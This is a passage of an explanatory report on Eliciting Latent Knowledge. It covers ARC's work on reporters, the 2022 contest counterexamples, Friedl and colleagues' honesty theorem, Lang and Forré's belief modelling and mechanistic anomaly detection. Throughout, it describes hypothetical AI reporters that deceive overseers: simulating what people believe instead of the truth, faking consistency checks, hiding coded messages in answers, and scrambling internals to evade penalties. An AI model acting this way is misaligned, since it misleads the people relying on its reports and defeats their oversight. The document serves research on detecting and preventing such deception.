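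This happens because tampering and a successful defence are rival explanations for the same video, so a person who accepts one has little reason to believe the other. The simulator receives far more reassuring videos than the human model predicts, and divides them between the two explanations. If the human model instead predicted too many, the correlation would be positive. The trainers would therefore check which way the human model errs and penalise the correlation that a simulator should produce.

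The two events might not actually be independent, for instance if the vault has the resources for only one. Christiano and colleagues say the simulator will still show the stronger negative correlation whenever people underestimate how often the diamond looks safe. This holds in the example, where the correlation coefficient would be about −0.1 for the translator and −0.3 for the simulator.

The penalty doesn't always favour the direct translator. Suppose that, given X, the predictor assigns a 25 per cent probability to tampering, the same to a successful defence, and no probability to both happening, while people still think the two are independent and have a 1 per cent chance each. The coefficient is then −0.33 for the translator and −0.32 for the simulator, so the penalty would slightly favour the simulator.

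### Faking the correlations

A bad reporter could pass this check without translating anything:

1. Compute the human simulator's answers.
2. Find a property X of the current input and two facts Y and Z that the simulator would correlate given X.
3. Work out whether the correlation would be negative or positive, by comparing human expectations with forecasts for many inputs that have X.
4. Shift the answers in the opposite direction without changing what they imply about the video.
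5. Repeat this for enough combinations of X, Y and Z.

In the example, the reporter could assign a probability of 28.94 per cent to tampering, 28.94 per cent to a safe diamond and 8.38 per cent to both. These answers treat tampering and safety as independent, because 0.2894² is about 0.0838. They also imply a probability of about 49.5 per cent that the diamond looks safe, which matches the predictor's. But the reporter's probability that the diamond is safe is 29 times the true one.

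Christiano and colleagues note that such a reporter could look more consistent than the direct translator, because it can push the correlations further in the direction the trainers reward. They don't know whether this rules out the whole approach.

Of the five steps, only the comparison with forecasts depends on the size of the predictor. Running the full predictor on many inputs might take more computation than translating honestly. Using a model of intermediate size instead avoids this. In the paper's example, the human net has size *N*, the intermediate model 2*N* and the predictor 10¹²*N*. If the bad reporter runs the intermediate model 1,000 times, it processes 2,000*N* nodes. A translator that had to read 1 per cent of the predictor would process 10¹⁰*N*, which is five million times as many.

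The weak point is that the intermediate model has to represent which way people are wrong. It may include the memory trick, but a model only twice the size of the human's will miss any mechanism that only the predictor captures. The bad reporter would have no basis for shifting its answers about such a mechanism, so the check could catch it. The breaker can reply that the reporter doesn't have to pass every check, since a lower penalty for computation may outweigh some failures. Whether it does depends on how many human errors the intermediate model detects, which nobody has estimated.

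### Why the problem no longer looked fundamentally hard

Christiano and colleagues call their case against consistency checks "very far from watertight". They think it quite possible that some check gives the translator a large advantage in computation. They argue more generally that there is probably always a way to cheat, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth, and in practice people also rely on a preference for simple explanations that have worked before. They add that the computation needed to cheat depends mostly on the human model, so cheating should take less computation than translation if the predictor is large enough.

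Their counterexample to penalising reporters that work with many predictors isn't fully settled either. A good predictor has to contain information about how the world starts out, including what people are like, so its description may not be as short as the counterexample assumes. They doubt that this makes the penalty work, for the same reason they doubt that a predictor's model of people makes ELK easier.

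The researchers at first thought the "hard core" of the problem was to find any loss function that prefers the direct translator to the human simulator, but several of their techniques seemed to do this in the simplest version of the counterexample. The original simulator waits for the end of the video, works with almost any predictor and produces strange correlations, all of which a penalty can target. To defeat the penalties, the breaker had to invent more elaborate reporters and make further assumptions about the world. The researchers concluded that there might be no fundamental difficulty, only many technical difficulties with particular approaches. If there was a fundamental difficulty, they thought no known counterexample captured it cleanly.

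They were also encouraged that some of the elaborate reporters have to translate. The reporter that stops early, for instance, looks both for arguments that the diamond is in the room and for arguments that people will believe it is. If the trainers knew its shortcuts, they could search for a translator that does well when combined with those shortcuts, then use the translator alone.

People usually won't know the shortcuts, but imitative generalization might find them. People with AI assistants would try to minimise the regularized loss themselves, and would learn both the translator and the shortcuts in a form they could use. Christiano and colleagues think there is a less than 50 per cent chance of improving the penalties enough for this plan to work.

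Another idea is to make the translator's description shorter. Suppose the predictor represents quarks. The reporter could specify that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the earth's mantle, then search for a function that fits those facts, instead of spelling out which arrangements of quarks are diamonds. A few facts might be enough to identify diamonds, whereas the simulator has to contain everything people believe about them. But the search must exclude functions that track what people believe about diamonds, and nobody knows whether a simple rule can do that. The researchers were most excited about a vaguer plan to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent.

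If they had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. Only one reporter then has to report the tampering, and a penalty that accidentally favours the simulator does less harm. This would stop working if training rewarded reporters for raising alarms or disagreeing with each other.

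The researchers' optimism reasonably reflects how the game had gone, since the breaker's cases had become more complicated. That trend is weaker evidence that a solution exists, because under the worst-case standard a complicated case counts as much as a simple one, and the breaker may combine all the unfavourable assumptions in a single world.

### The 2022 contest

The Alignment Research Center required contest entries to work in a world with all the difficult features at once, or to show that some of them were impossible or contradicted each other. In this world, translation can be arbitrarily complex and slow, while inference in the human net is easy. The predictor is huge but has a short description. A reporter can sometimes predict what people will believe before it can determine what is true. Tampering may leave no trace that any later experiment could reveal.

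An entry that forced the breaker to add something new to the test case earned at least $5,000. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that either seemed promising enough or needed a new idea to break.

Of the 197 proposals, 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 received honourable mentions of $1,000. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) awarded $274,000 in total, but nobody won the top prize. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* covers the first 30 proposals, which came from 25 people and earned $70,000. Sam Marks won the largest award in that round, $20,000. Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000 but was ineligible because he was on ARC's board.

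ARC grouped about 90 per cent of the submissions into families that fail for the same reason. The submissions in these families were designed to make training favour the translator directly.

| Proposal | What defeats it |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | The reporter uses the state as a random seed |
| Penalise reporters whose workings help to predict people | The reporter scrambles its human simulator so that nobody can reuse it |
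| Reward answers that are useful to another AI | The reporter hides information in its answers |
| Require answers to change continuously | The predictor's internal state may not change continuously with the world |
| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter reads | It may take fewer variables to tell what people will believe than what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | The compressor simulates a human and keeps only the human's conclusions |
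| Alter the predictor's state to change one answer, then check the others | The reporter detects the alteration and reads it as a description of what to pretend |
| Train reporters for a series of ever stronger predictors | The predictor adds a new way of predicting, for which a simulator is simpler than a translator |
| Let the predictor use the human model for part of its work | The reporter describes a fictional world that makes the human model do useful calculations |

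The random seed is the simplest of these tricks. Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict or sensitive to the predictor's state, because the simulator can't distinguish episodes with identical videos.

Suppose a person who watched the video would put the chance of tampering at 2 per cent. A bad reporter can turn the predictor's state into a number between 0 and 1, and report tampering if the number is below 0.02. Its answers vary with the predictor's state but give no information about whether anyone tampered with the camera. The Alignment Research Center considered this a version of a counterexample it had already listed, so the best of these proposals received only honourable mentions.

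The largest group of prizewinning proposals aimed to reward useful information rather than variety alone. In the most common version, a second AI reads the reporter's answers and tries to guess the predictor's internal state. A bad reporter could help the second AI by hiding a code in the wording. For example, a reporter that can phrase each answer in eight ways can pass on three bits with every answer.

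Entrants responded by allowing only short, standard answers and requiring them to be consistent with each other. The reporter can still put its code into its answers about facts the video doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The trainers can avoid irrelevant questions like that one, but the video also doesn't settle whether anyone has tampered with the camera. ARC wasn't sure that such a code would always be feasible to compute, so it treated the counterexample as an additional pessimistic assumption and awarded prizes to proposals that only this counterexample defeated.

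The fictional-world counterexample also defeats a family of proposals similar to Turner's design. The reporter could get a calculation done by telling the human model that a computer in the corner of the room is running it, and that what happens next depends on the result. The human model would then do useful computation while holding beliefs that have almost nothing to do with the diamond.

Other entries relied less on the reporter's internal workings. One idea was to train the reporter on the judgements of increasingly careful evaluators, hoping it would extrapolate to the truth. The reporter might instead copy an evaluator who is more careful than any in the training data but still misses some tampering.

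Another proposal was to reward answers that help a person predict the video. The simulator's answers do this better than honest ones, because they describe a world in which human expectations lead to the right forecast.

The Alignment Research Center had already considered proposals for extra sensors and experiments, and paid $11,000 in retroactive prizes for four earlier submissions. Its *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes how these approaches could fail. If the trainers hide extra sensors from the predictor, a simulator may be able to work out where they are and predict their readings too.

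If an AI designs experiments to expose tampering, it may produce evidence of tampering in a room where there was none. Counting the steps each experiment takes may not distinguish the two cases. Suppose that 10*n* + 100 steps of tampering take *n* steps to undo. Exposing 2,100 steps of tampering then takes 200 steps, whereas faking a problem in an untouched room could take little more than 100, so the tampered room would look safer than the untouched one.

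### Requiring continuous answers

Marks proposed that the reporter's answers should change only a little when the world changes only a little. The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with a robber who puts a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the room with the diamond in it. On his first attempt the screen takes one second to go up, and on each later attempt it takes half as long as before. By the tenth it takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up entirely between two frames of the video.

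The direct translator reports on every attempt that the robber has taken the diamond. The simulator reports the same on the first nine attempts, because a viewer would see the screen going up, but on the tenth it reports that the diamond is safe. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, but a viewer would believe very different things after each.

To exploit this, the trainers could look for pairs of episodes in which the predictor's states z and z′ are close together, and penalise

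|r(z) − r(z′)|,

where r is the probability that the reporter gives to the diamond being safe. Between the ninth and tenth attempts, this is about 0 for the translator and about 1 for the simulator. The trainers would apply the penalty to questions whose answers ought to change continuously, such as the positions of objects.

The method assumes that similar internal states of the predictor represent similar situations. But a predictor might store its conclusions as sentences, in which case inserting "not" would change the state only slightly while greatly changing what it represents. The direct translator would then have to change its answer abruptly, and the penalty could favour a simulator.

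A builder could require the predictor to use a more continuous representation, but it isn't clear that one always exists. Even in simple physics, a tiny difference in the momentum of a ball rolling towards the top of a hill can decide which side it ends up on a few seconds later. ARC had not found a definition of continuity that avoided these problems, or one under which the translator was reliably more continuous than the simulator.

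### Whether any entry survived

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) found a counterexample to every family of proposals it described, and it named no entry that avoided all of them. A prize shows only that an entry handled the counterexamples ARC had listed before judging it. ARC was surprised by how many entrants arrived at the same ideas. The overlap may mean that they had found nearly all the obvious approaches, but they had also all started from the same description of the problem.

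The counterexample to the compression proposals is less secure than some others, because the bad compressor has to find a short code for the human's conclusions. The most straightforward way is to list every possible world, and ARC did not know whether a feasible method would always exist. It thought these proposals did make a bad reporter's job harder, and in practice it expected the best compressor to translate in some places and simulate a human in others.

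Several of the other counterexamples, including the random seed and the scrambled simulator, depend on the assumption that simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating. If a builder could show that this is false for the predictors people actually train, several of the rejected proposals would be worth trying again, though not under the worst-case standard.

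## Whether different concepts are the source of the difficulty

ELK contains two difficulties that are easy to confuse. The first is that the direct translator and the human simulator behave alike in training, so the labels don't determine which one is learned. The second is that if the predictor's concepts are unlike human ones, nobody knows what the direct translator should compute. Ontology identification is named for the second difficulty, but most of the training penalties address the first.

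People can share every concept with a machine and still know less than it does. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that streams its camera and lidar readings to a human operator. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. The operator and the drone both think of the surroundings as objects with sizes and shapes, and both have all the readings. But the operator can't interpret the points, so the drone has much better estimates of what is around it. The operator would have to elicit this knowledge even though there is no ontology mismatch.

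If training can produce the wrong reporter even without an ontology mismatch, unfamiliar concepts aren't what makes the choice between reporters hard. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem covers this case, because they assume there is no mismatch.

### Honest answers and true answers

Friedl and colleagues describe the world with a causal influence diagram, which adds decision and utility nodes to a Bayes net. Here the decision node D holds the agent's answer, and the utility node U holds the reward it receives in training. The diagram M* represents the world as it is, and Mᴬ represents the agent's beliefs. Each question is about the value of some variable Y. When the agent answers, it observes pa, the values of the nodes that point to D.

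They make these assumptions:

- M* and Mᴬ contain the same variables, and every question refers unambiguously to one of them.
- The agent is never mistaken about what it observes.
- The agent makes the best possible use of its model, so the cost of computation plays no role.
- The reward cannot depend directly on variables that the developers do not observe.

An answer D = y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if y is the agent's own best guess, that is, if

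Pr(Y = y | pa) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | pa) for every possible value ŷ,

where Pr is the probability according to Mᴬ. A football referee who relies on linesmen with a 99 per cent success rate will sometimes give an honest but false decision. So will a referee whose linesmen are always right but who believes that somebody has bribed them. The first lacks information and the second has a bad model of the world.

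A capable enough agent with enough information makes neither kind of mistake, so its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Rewarding true answers also encourages honesty in less capable agents, because an agent gets the most reward on average by stating its best guess. The difficulty arises when nobody can check whether an answer is true.

### The theorem about code

Suppose an agent learns to judge whether code is correct. Y is whether the code is actually correct, E is a human engineer's verdict, and D is the agent's verdict. The agent's reward is 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. The developers hope that the agent will later judge code with failures too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that always gives the engineer's verdict an "evaluation simulator", a more general name for the human simulator, since the evaluator need not be a person.

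Their Theorem 5.1 concerns an engineer who makes learnable mistakes. This means that in some training situation, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth:

argmax Pr(E = y | pa) ≠ argmax Pr(Y = y | pa),

where argmax picks the value y with the highest probability. Every agent that is optimal in all the training situations is then dishonest, and is an evaluation simulator.

As an invented example, suppose the engineer misses a certain memory bug in 70 per cent of the programs that contain it, and the agent can't tell in which ones the engineer will miss it. The true answer for such a program is "incorrect", but the engineer will probably judge it "correct", so the agent earns more on average by answering "correct". If the engineer misses the bug in only 30 per cent of cases, the honest answer earns more.

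The theorem refines the earlier point that wrong labels favour the human simulator. They do so only if the mistakes are predictable, because if the engineer simply slipped, a model of the engineer would not have predicted the slip either.

Theorem 5.2 assumes that the engineer's verdict is right in every situation available for training but wrong in some other situation. If the training strategy is indifferent between all agents that are optimal in every situation available for training, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

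The proof compares two reward functions:

honest reward: 1 if D is the most probable value of Y given pa, otherwise 0

matching reward: 1 if D = E, otherwise 0

Throughout S, the most probable verdict is also the most probable truth, so the same behaviour is optimal for matching the verdict and for telling the truth. In at least one situation outside S, these goals require different answers. An agent that always maximises the reward for matching the verdict is therefore optimal in training but dishonest when it later meets that situation. If a strategy might produce any agent that is optimal in training, it might produce this one.

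The last step depends on the definition of "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. The theorem therefore establishes what developers can't rule out, but not how probable it is. It would still apply to a strategy that produced the honest agent 999 times in 1,000, if nobody could tell in advance which times.

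Friedl and colleagues also summarise the result more broadly, saying that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour can guarantee honesty. The proof shows this only if every such strategy is indifferent. Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights using only its errors, yet it may reach some kinds of function more easily than others. Developers who understood that bias well enough could rule out the simulator without looking inside the network.

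Friedl and colleagues' example of a strategy that isn't indifferent is to keep training until the agent reaches a certain level of capability. This separates capable agents from less capable ones, but it can't separate the simulator from the honest agent, because they do equally well in training. To separate those two, a strategy has to use something besides performance, such as the agent's size, speed or internal workings. The penalties that Christiano and colleagues considered are attempts to use such properties, and the theorem doesn't rule out any of them.

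The usual ways of rewarding honesty don't solve this problem either. Proper scoring rules give forecasters the highest expected score for reporting their true beliefs, and in some auctions bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. But these mechanisms work on agents whose goals are already fixed, and reward them in the situation where honesty is wanted. In ELK, training has to shape the agent so that it stays honest when nobody will ever score its answer.

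### What mismatch adds to the problem of choice

If the predictor uses the same concepts as people, a preference for small, fast reporters might favor a translator over a simulator when both fit the training labels. Suppose the predictor has 10¹³ nodes, one of which stands for whether the diamond is in the room. A translator for this one question only has to read that node, and specifying which node to read takes about 43 bits (log₂ 10¹³). A simulator that builds its own model of a person needs a description of how people interpret video, which is certainly longer. It is also slower, because it has to interpret the video while the translator only looks up a number.

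Every counterexample that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) listed for its contest starts from a mismatch between the predictor's Bayes net and the human's. This mismatch allows the translator to be longer and slower than the simulator. Even the trick of using the predictor's state as a random seed depends on this. Mismatch therefore matters to ARC's argument largely because it can prevent simplicity and speed from working as tie-breakers between the translator and the simulator.

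However, the tie-breakers can also fail without a difference in concepts. The engineer's verdict E is a variable in the diagram that Friedl and colleagues use, and a highly capable agent learns the whole diagram. For such an agent, the honest reporter reads the node for the truth and the simulator reads the node for the verdict, and by the same count each takes 43 bits. Christiano and colleagues set aside this kind of simulator, which borrows the predictor's model of people.

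| Situation | Do perfect labels decide? | Do size and speed decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Same concepts, and the predictor has no model of the labeller | No | Probably, in favour of the translator |
| Same concepts, and the predictor models the labeller | No | No, since each reporter reads one node |
| Different concepts | No | Possibly, in favour of the simulator |

The theorem itself can't confirm any entry in the last column, because its agents compute for free.

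Mismatch also makes it harder for people to check a reporter by hand. If the truth and the verdict each had a node, researchers could in principle change one of them and see whether the forecast changes. Removing the diamond should change what a second thief is predicted to do when he opens the case, whereas changing only what the owner believes should not. If the predictor has no node for the diamond, researchers can't run such a simple test. In the worst cases of mismatch, it may be unclear what the right answer is, and no tie-breaker can help with that.

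### When a linear translation is enough

Different concepts need not leave any ambiguity if the translation between them has a simple enough form. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) study how to learn what people value from ratings based on mistaken beliefs. They propose modelling what the person believed about the AI's behaviour and using that belief to interpret each rating.

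The idea comes down to linear algebra. Let φ(x) be a list of numbers that describes case x in human terms, one for each feature the person cares about. Let b(x) be what the person believes these numbers to be. If the person gives each feature a fixed weight and v is the list of weights, then

true value of the case: v · φ(x)

the person's rating: v · b(x)

where the dot means multiplying each weight by its feature and adding up the results. The task is to find the true values without being told v.

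Two lists of weights v and v′ fit the same ratings if (v − v′) · b(x) = 0 in every rated case. Their difference is harmless if (v − v′) · φ(x) is also 0 in every case that could arise. The ambiguity therefore disappears exactly when all weights that fit the same ratings differ only harmlessly. With finitely many features, this means every φ(x) is a weighted sum of the beliefs b in the rated cases.

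Lang and Forré also use vulnerabilities in code as an example, though the numbers here are invented. The features are whether a program works and whether it has a vulnerability.

| Program | Reality | Belief | Rating | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works, safe | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 10 | 10 |
| Works, obvious vulnerability | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | −40 | −40 |
| Works, hidden vulnerability | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 10 | −40 |

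Someone who takes the ratings at face value will conclude that hidden vulnerabilities are fine. If we also know what the person believed about each program, we can infer from the first two programs that v = (10, −50), so the third is worth −40 even though the person rated it 10. Without the second program, every belief would be (1, 0), and the weight of a vulnerability could be any number.

So far the features are human ones. Now let ψ(x) describe the case in the AI's own features, and let β(x) describe the person's beliefs in those same features. Two conditions are enough to recover the true values:

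1. There is a linear map T that translates both descriptions into human terms, so that φ(x) = Tψ(x) and b(x) = Tβ(x) in every case.
2. Every ψ(x) is a weighted sum of the β(x) in the rated cases.

One then looks for any weights w on the AI's features that reproduce the ratings, so that w · β(x) equals the rating in each rated case. By the second condition, one can write the description of a new case as ψ(x) = Σ cᵢβ(xᵢ), where the cᵢ are numbers and the xᵢ are rated cases. Then

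w · ψ(x) = Σ cᵢ w · β(xᵢ) = Σ cᵢ v · Tβ(xᵢ) = v · Tψ(x) = v · φ(x),

which is the true value. The map T has to exist, but nobody has to know it. If the person fully understands some of the rated cases, β(x) = ψ(x) in those cases, and they satisfy the second condition by themselves as long as they are varied enough.

Lang and Forré recover the value of a course of events, whereas a reporter has to answer questions. But the same algebra would work for a question about a single feature. If v gives the diamond's presence a weight of 1 and every other feature a weight of 0, then v · b(x) is the person's answer, v · φ(x) is the true answer, and w · ψ(x) is a direct translator.

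This also avoids the problem in Theorem 5.1. If an engineer rewards a reporter for matching verdicts, the reporter has to copy the engineer's learnable mistakes. Here the trainers match each verdict to what the engineer believed, then apply the weights to what actually happened. The resulting reporter predicts the verdicts less accurately than a simulator would, but it is right where the engineer is wrong.

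This approach requires a good model of what the person believes, expressed in terms of the AI's features. Lang and Forré don't need the model to be exact. A broader model that "covers" the exact one is enough, and they propose to build such models from foundation models, the large general-purpose networks that developers adapt to many tasks. The approach uses the model of human beliefs to correct human mistakes, though such a model is also what made the human simulator dangerous.

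The conditions fail in the cases that worry ARC most. Suppose the diamond is in the room if two of the predictor's nodes, p and q, have equal values. If the values can only be 0 or 1, a formula for equality is 1 − p − q + 2pq. The product pq makes this non-linear, so no linear map on the nodes can compute it. Treating each product as an extra feature restores linearity. But 1,000 nodes have 499,500 products of two different nodes, so the second condition may then require about half a million independent beliefs in the rated cases. A more complicated concept would need products of three or even thirty nodes.

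The attack on the camera's memory that exploits an undiscovered fact about transistors violates the second condition. If nobody has ever believed that such an attack took place, no combination of the rated beliefs contains it, and the ratings are compatible with any weight for it. Meeting the condition requires somebody to have suspected such an attack, but it doesn't require correct labels for such attacks, because a mistaken suspicion would provide the same information about v as a correct one.

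### Whether a safe translator could be extended without limit

According to a 2022 argument, no automatic procedure can find a safe translation from a limited set of labels, because one could repeat such a procedure until it became a perfect oracle. The argument starts from a set C of cases in which a yes-or-no question has an objective answer. In each round, the hypothetical procedure finds a reporter that may wrongly answer "no" but never wrongly answers "yes", and the trainers add its new "yes" answers to the labels. They then train another predictor, perhaps on different sensors, and accept a "yes" from any reporter found so far. The collection of reporters never wrongly answers "yes", because none of its members does. If each round adds a new correct "yes" whenever one remains to be found, the process can stop only when the collection answers every case in C correctly.

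A few easy labels seem to be too little to determine how concepts extend to unfamiliar cases. Suppose a surgical robot could turn a dog into its mirror image, molecule by molecule. The dog would look healthy, even in an autopsy, but it would starve because its body could not use any food on Earth. A mirrored diamond would be as good as before. To extend "in the vault" to the mirrored diamond but not "healthy" to the mirrored dog, the procedure would need information about what people want from dogs and diamonds, but the labels cover only factual questions. A procedure that stops before such cases would need the same information to decide where to stop.

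The people who made this argument concluded that no such procedure exists, but acknowledged that they had not proved it. Critics have raised several objections.

C begins as a set of cases with objective answers and ends up including cases where the concept itself is in doubt. Christiano and colleagues accept any answer in the doubtful cases, so their reporter doesn't have to distinguish them from the cases with objective answers.

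That freedom could be dangerous, since a search for plans might favor unclear cases in which the reporter happens to answer "yes". Asking about causes, as ARC often does, helps with this. The dog's owner can ask whether it looks healthy because the robot repaired its leg and left the rest of its body alone. For the mirrored dog, the answer is plainly no, whatever "healthy" means. The owner can then reject the plan without learning anything about mirrored molecules.

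Another objection is that repetition cannot create evidence. Averaged over everything one might observe, the probability of a hypothesis after an observation must equal its probability before:

Σ Pr(e) · Pr(h | e) = Pr(h),

where h is the hypothesis and the sum runs over the possible observations e. A label that the procedure works out from earlier labels is not a new observation of what people mean by "diamond". If the thousandth set of labels really follows from the first, a single, more thorough inference would have reached it too. New sensors provide more evidence about the world, but people have still explained their words only through the original labels.

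Defenders of the argument accept this point but reply that nobody knows how much the original labels imply, so the repetition might just be a slow way of working it out. That is fair, but it makes the result less paradoxical. If the labels and the structure of the world together determine what "diamond" means in all clear cases, they explain where the procedure got its information.

The repetition also works only if every round is guaranteed to be correct. If each round independently had a 99 per cent chance of being correct, the chance of no mistake in 100 rounds would be about 37 per cent, and in 500 rounds less than 1 per cent. Combining several reporters could make each round safer, but reporters that learned from the same labels may share the same mistake. A more natural procedure would become less confident as it moved away from the cases people had labelled, and it would never treat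 its own guesses as equal to human labels.

Endless improvement also doesn't have to lead very far. Suppose a reporter decides whether Hungarian essays are about astrology, but only handles essays up to a certain length. We can improve it by letting it delete one blank space from the end of an essay that is too long. Each round of improvement lets it handle essays with one more blank at the end, and this can continue forever without making it any better at recognizing astrology.

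The simplest objection resembles the proof of Theorem 5.2. People could give the same easy labels in two worlds where the true answer to some harder question is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. A reporter that must never wrongly answer "yes" has to answer "no" in both, unless it can distinguish them by something other than the labels. Taken strictly, this would also make it impossible to learn the difference between cats and dogs from pictures, which networks do routinely. They succeed because they favour some ways of extending a concept over others, and the right way is usually among those they favour. The iteration argument therefore counts against a perfect guarantee based on labels alone, but much less against a method that combines labels with a good preference among reporters, though nobody has such a preference that works in the worst case.

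### Interpretations that only make the labels true

A different objection applies even if training is certain to produce a reporter that translates, in the sense that it links each word to something in the predictor's net and reads off the answer. The reporter might still link the words to the wrong things. In logic, an interpretation specifies what the words in a set of sentences refer to. Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", is true under some interpretation. Making the labellers' answers true is therefore a weak requirement. In a large enough net, "diamond" might refer to the predictor's representation of eggs and every answer in the training data would still be true.

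More labels would eliminate most accidents of this kind. If the predictor's 10¹³ nodes behaved like independent coin tosses, about 9.5 million of them would agree with any 20 yes-or-no labels by chance. With 100 labels, the chance that any node agreed with all of them would be less than one in 10¹⁷. Combinations of nodes offer many more candidates, but a penalty for complexity limits them.

An interpretation that agrees with the labels for a reason is much harder to eliminate. One that maps "the diamond is safe" to the node for "people believe that the diamond is safe" will match a billion labels as easily as a hundred. A reporter could also work out what the labeller would say and then construct an interpretation that makes that answer true. It would behave like a human simulator but look like a translator, because all its answers would be true of the net under some interpretation. The objection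 therefore brings back the problem of choosing among reporters that all translate.

Requiring the answers to be true of the world as well as of the net might rule out such interpretations, but somebody would have to find out what is true, which is the slow scientific work the owner hoped to avoid. The requirement also sets the wrong target when the predictor is mistaken, because the owner wants to know the predictor's conclusion even if it is wrong.

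*ELK Thought Dump* examines what it could mean for the beliefs of two agents to correspond. If Alice judges whether Bob's beliefs are true, she can only compare them with her own. A perfect correspondence shows only that they agree, and if Alice is wrong, she will misjudge Bob. It is therefore risky to look for the translation under which a predictor and a human agree most. The owner of the SmartVault needs the predictor's answer most when the predictor and the human disagree, so a good translation has to allow for disagreement, which the human simulator never produces.

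Narrow elicitation answers part of the objection. It specifies when an interpretation is wrong, though it doesn't provide a test that picks out the intended one. A predictor that can forecast what people would say about diamonds and eggs in nearly any situation has enough information to distinguish the two words, and an interpretation that confuses them gives plainly wrong answers. An interpretation that confuses the diamond's presence with people's belief that it is there also gives plainly wrong answers when a thief hacks the camera.

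Some words look clear only because their users know too little. In 1763 nobody knew that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose the vault at that time held a piece of jadeite, and a plan would chemically turn it into nephrite. A reporter could correctly answer "yes" when asked whether the jade is still there, and an owner who would have cared about the difference would never learn of it. The question about causes works here too. If the owner asks whether the stone looks the same because nobody has done anything to it, the answer is clearly "no".

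### Whether a correct translation exists

Christiano and colleagues could not say why the functions hᵢ = fᵢ(z) should exist. For a clear question, the only requirement is that the same predictor state z never goes with both "yes" and "no" as the right answer h. If it does, the state does not determine the answer, and a reporter can give at most a probability.

The function also doesn't have to be unique. Two translators can both be correct even if they differ in every case where human concepts give no clear answer, such as the chair that somebody replaces piece by piece. They have to agree only where the answer is clear. So the doubts about mirrored dogs and jade don't show that no correct translation exists.

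But a function of the state z can give a correct answer without reporting what the predictor knows. For example, z includes the video, which might show an encrypted note whose contents nobody has read, including the predictor. Some function of z gives those contents, but a reporter that computed it would be decrypting the note itself. The function we want has to use conclusions the predictor has already reached. Specifying it again requires an account of what it means for a model to know something, which Christiano and colleagues left to human judgement.

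In every labelled episode, the diamond is present exactly when people believe it is, so the labels can't distinguish its presence from their belief. But the two have different causes and effects. A method that could find those causes and effects inside the predictor could use them to tell the two apart, even without an episode in which people are wrong.

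## Finding a concept through the cause of a correlation

Since 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried to use differences in cause to distinguish the diamond's presence from people's belief that it is present. Its researchers start from a correlation that people have noticed, such as several cameras all showing the same diamond. They then look for the mechanism inside the predictor that produces this correlation, and check whether the same mechanism is operating in a new case. They no longer look for a dictionary that defines each human concept in the predictor's variables.

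### From consistent answers to the reasons for them

The idea grew out of the consistency checks of 2021. A human simulator may pass such checks, but its answers are consistent because a single model of a person produces them, while the direct translator's are consistent because they describe the same world. Christiano and colleagues thought this difference might be detectable. They expected to run into philosophical problems that alignment researchers had struggled with for years, but thought that having two specific reporters to tell apart would help.

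A year later, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was working almost entirely on this idea. Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022) applies it to the predictor's forecasts instead of the reporter's answers. A forecast that shows the diamond is a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels have to form the image, the cameras have to agree from different angles, and the diamond has to look the same from one moment to the next. Something in the predictor's weights must produce this pattern. One predictor might have persistent objects as a basic part of its model, while another might simulate photons bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms. People can refer to "whatever normally causes this pattern" without knowing which kind of predictor they have.

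Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of the video. The image stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and made an object that reflects light in the same way, whereas normally it stays the same because the diamond's atoms are stable. ARC proposes to identify the normal reason from episodes without tampering, and to distrust any plan for which the predictor predicts that the diamond will appear for a different reason. Christiano thinks we can plausibly say that a robber has not stolen the diamond if the normal reason still holds after what he does.

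### Two sensors and a glider

*Finding gliders in the game of life* (Christiano, 2022) works through a small case in which nobody knows the correct translation. In the 2021 Game of Life example, by contrast, the translation was given and the question was how much computation it takes.

Some scientists observe the grid through two sensors, A and B, which lie on a diagonal 25 cells apart. Each sensor reports whether its own cell is alive, and each fires on 0.1 per cent of timesteps. If they were independent, A would fire and B would follow exactly 100 steps later on 0.0001 per cent of timesteps. The scientists see this happen on 0.01 per cent, which is 100 times as often. They suspect that some object travels from A to B, and they call it a glider, but they have no idea that it consists of five live cells. (A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so it covers the distance in 100.)

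The scientists train a model that reproduces the sensor readings. It fills a large grid at random with 10 per cent of the cells alive, applies the rules of the game for 1,000 steps, and outputs what the sensors would report. The scientists can inspect this computation but don't know what its parts stand for. They look for an argument that predicts how often the pattern occurs from the structure of the computation.

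The simplest argument treats all cells as independent at every step. It gives each cell a 5 per cent chance of being alive after one step and about 0.75 per cent after two, and the figure keeps falling. After the first step these estimates are too low, because live cells cluster together and some groups settle into stable debris. The more serious problem is that this argument also makes A and B independent, so it explains nothing about the pattern. A better argument adds a chain of events:

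1. The starting grid contains a glider at a given place with a probability of about 0.004 per cent. (Five particular cells are all alive with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.001 per cent, and a glider flying in a given direction can have any of four shapes.)
2. By the simple argument, the cells in its path are probably empty.
3. If they are, the glider passes through A and, 100 steps later, through B.

This argument predicts that the pattern occurs on 0.004 per cent of timesteps, which is 40 times the rate for independent sensors and two fifths of the observed rate. It leaves out gliders that form later and underestimates the debris, but one could refine it.

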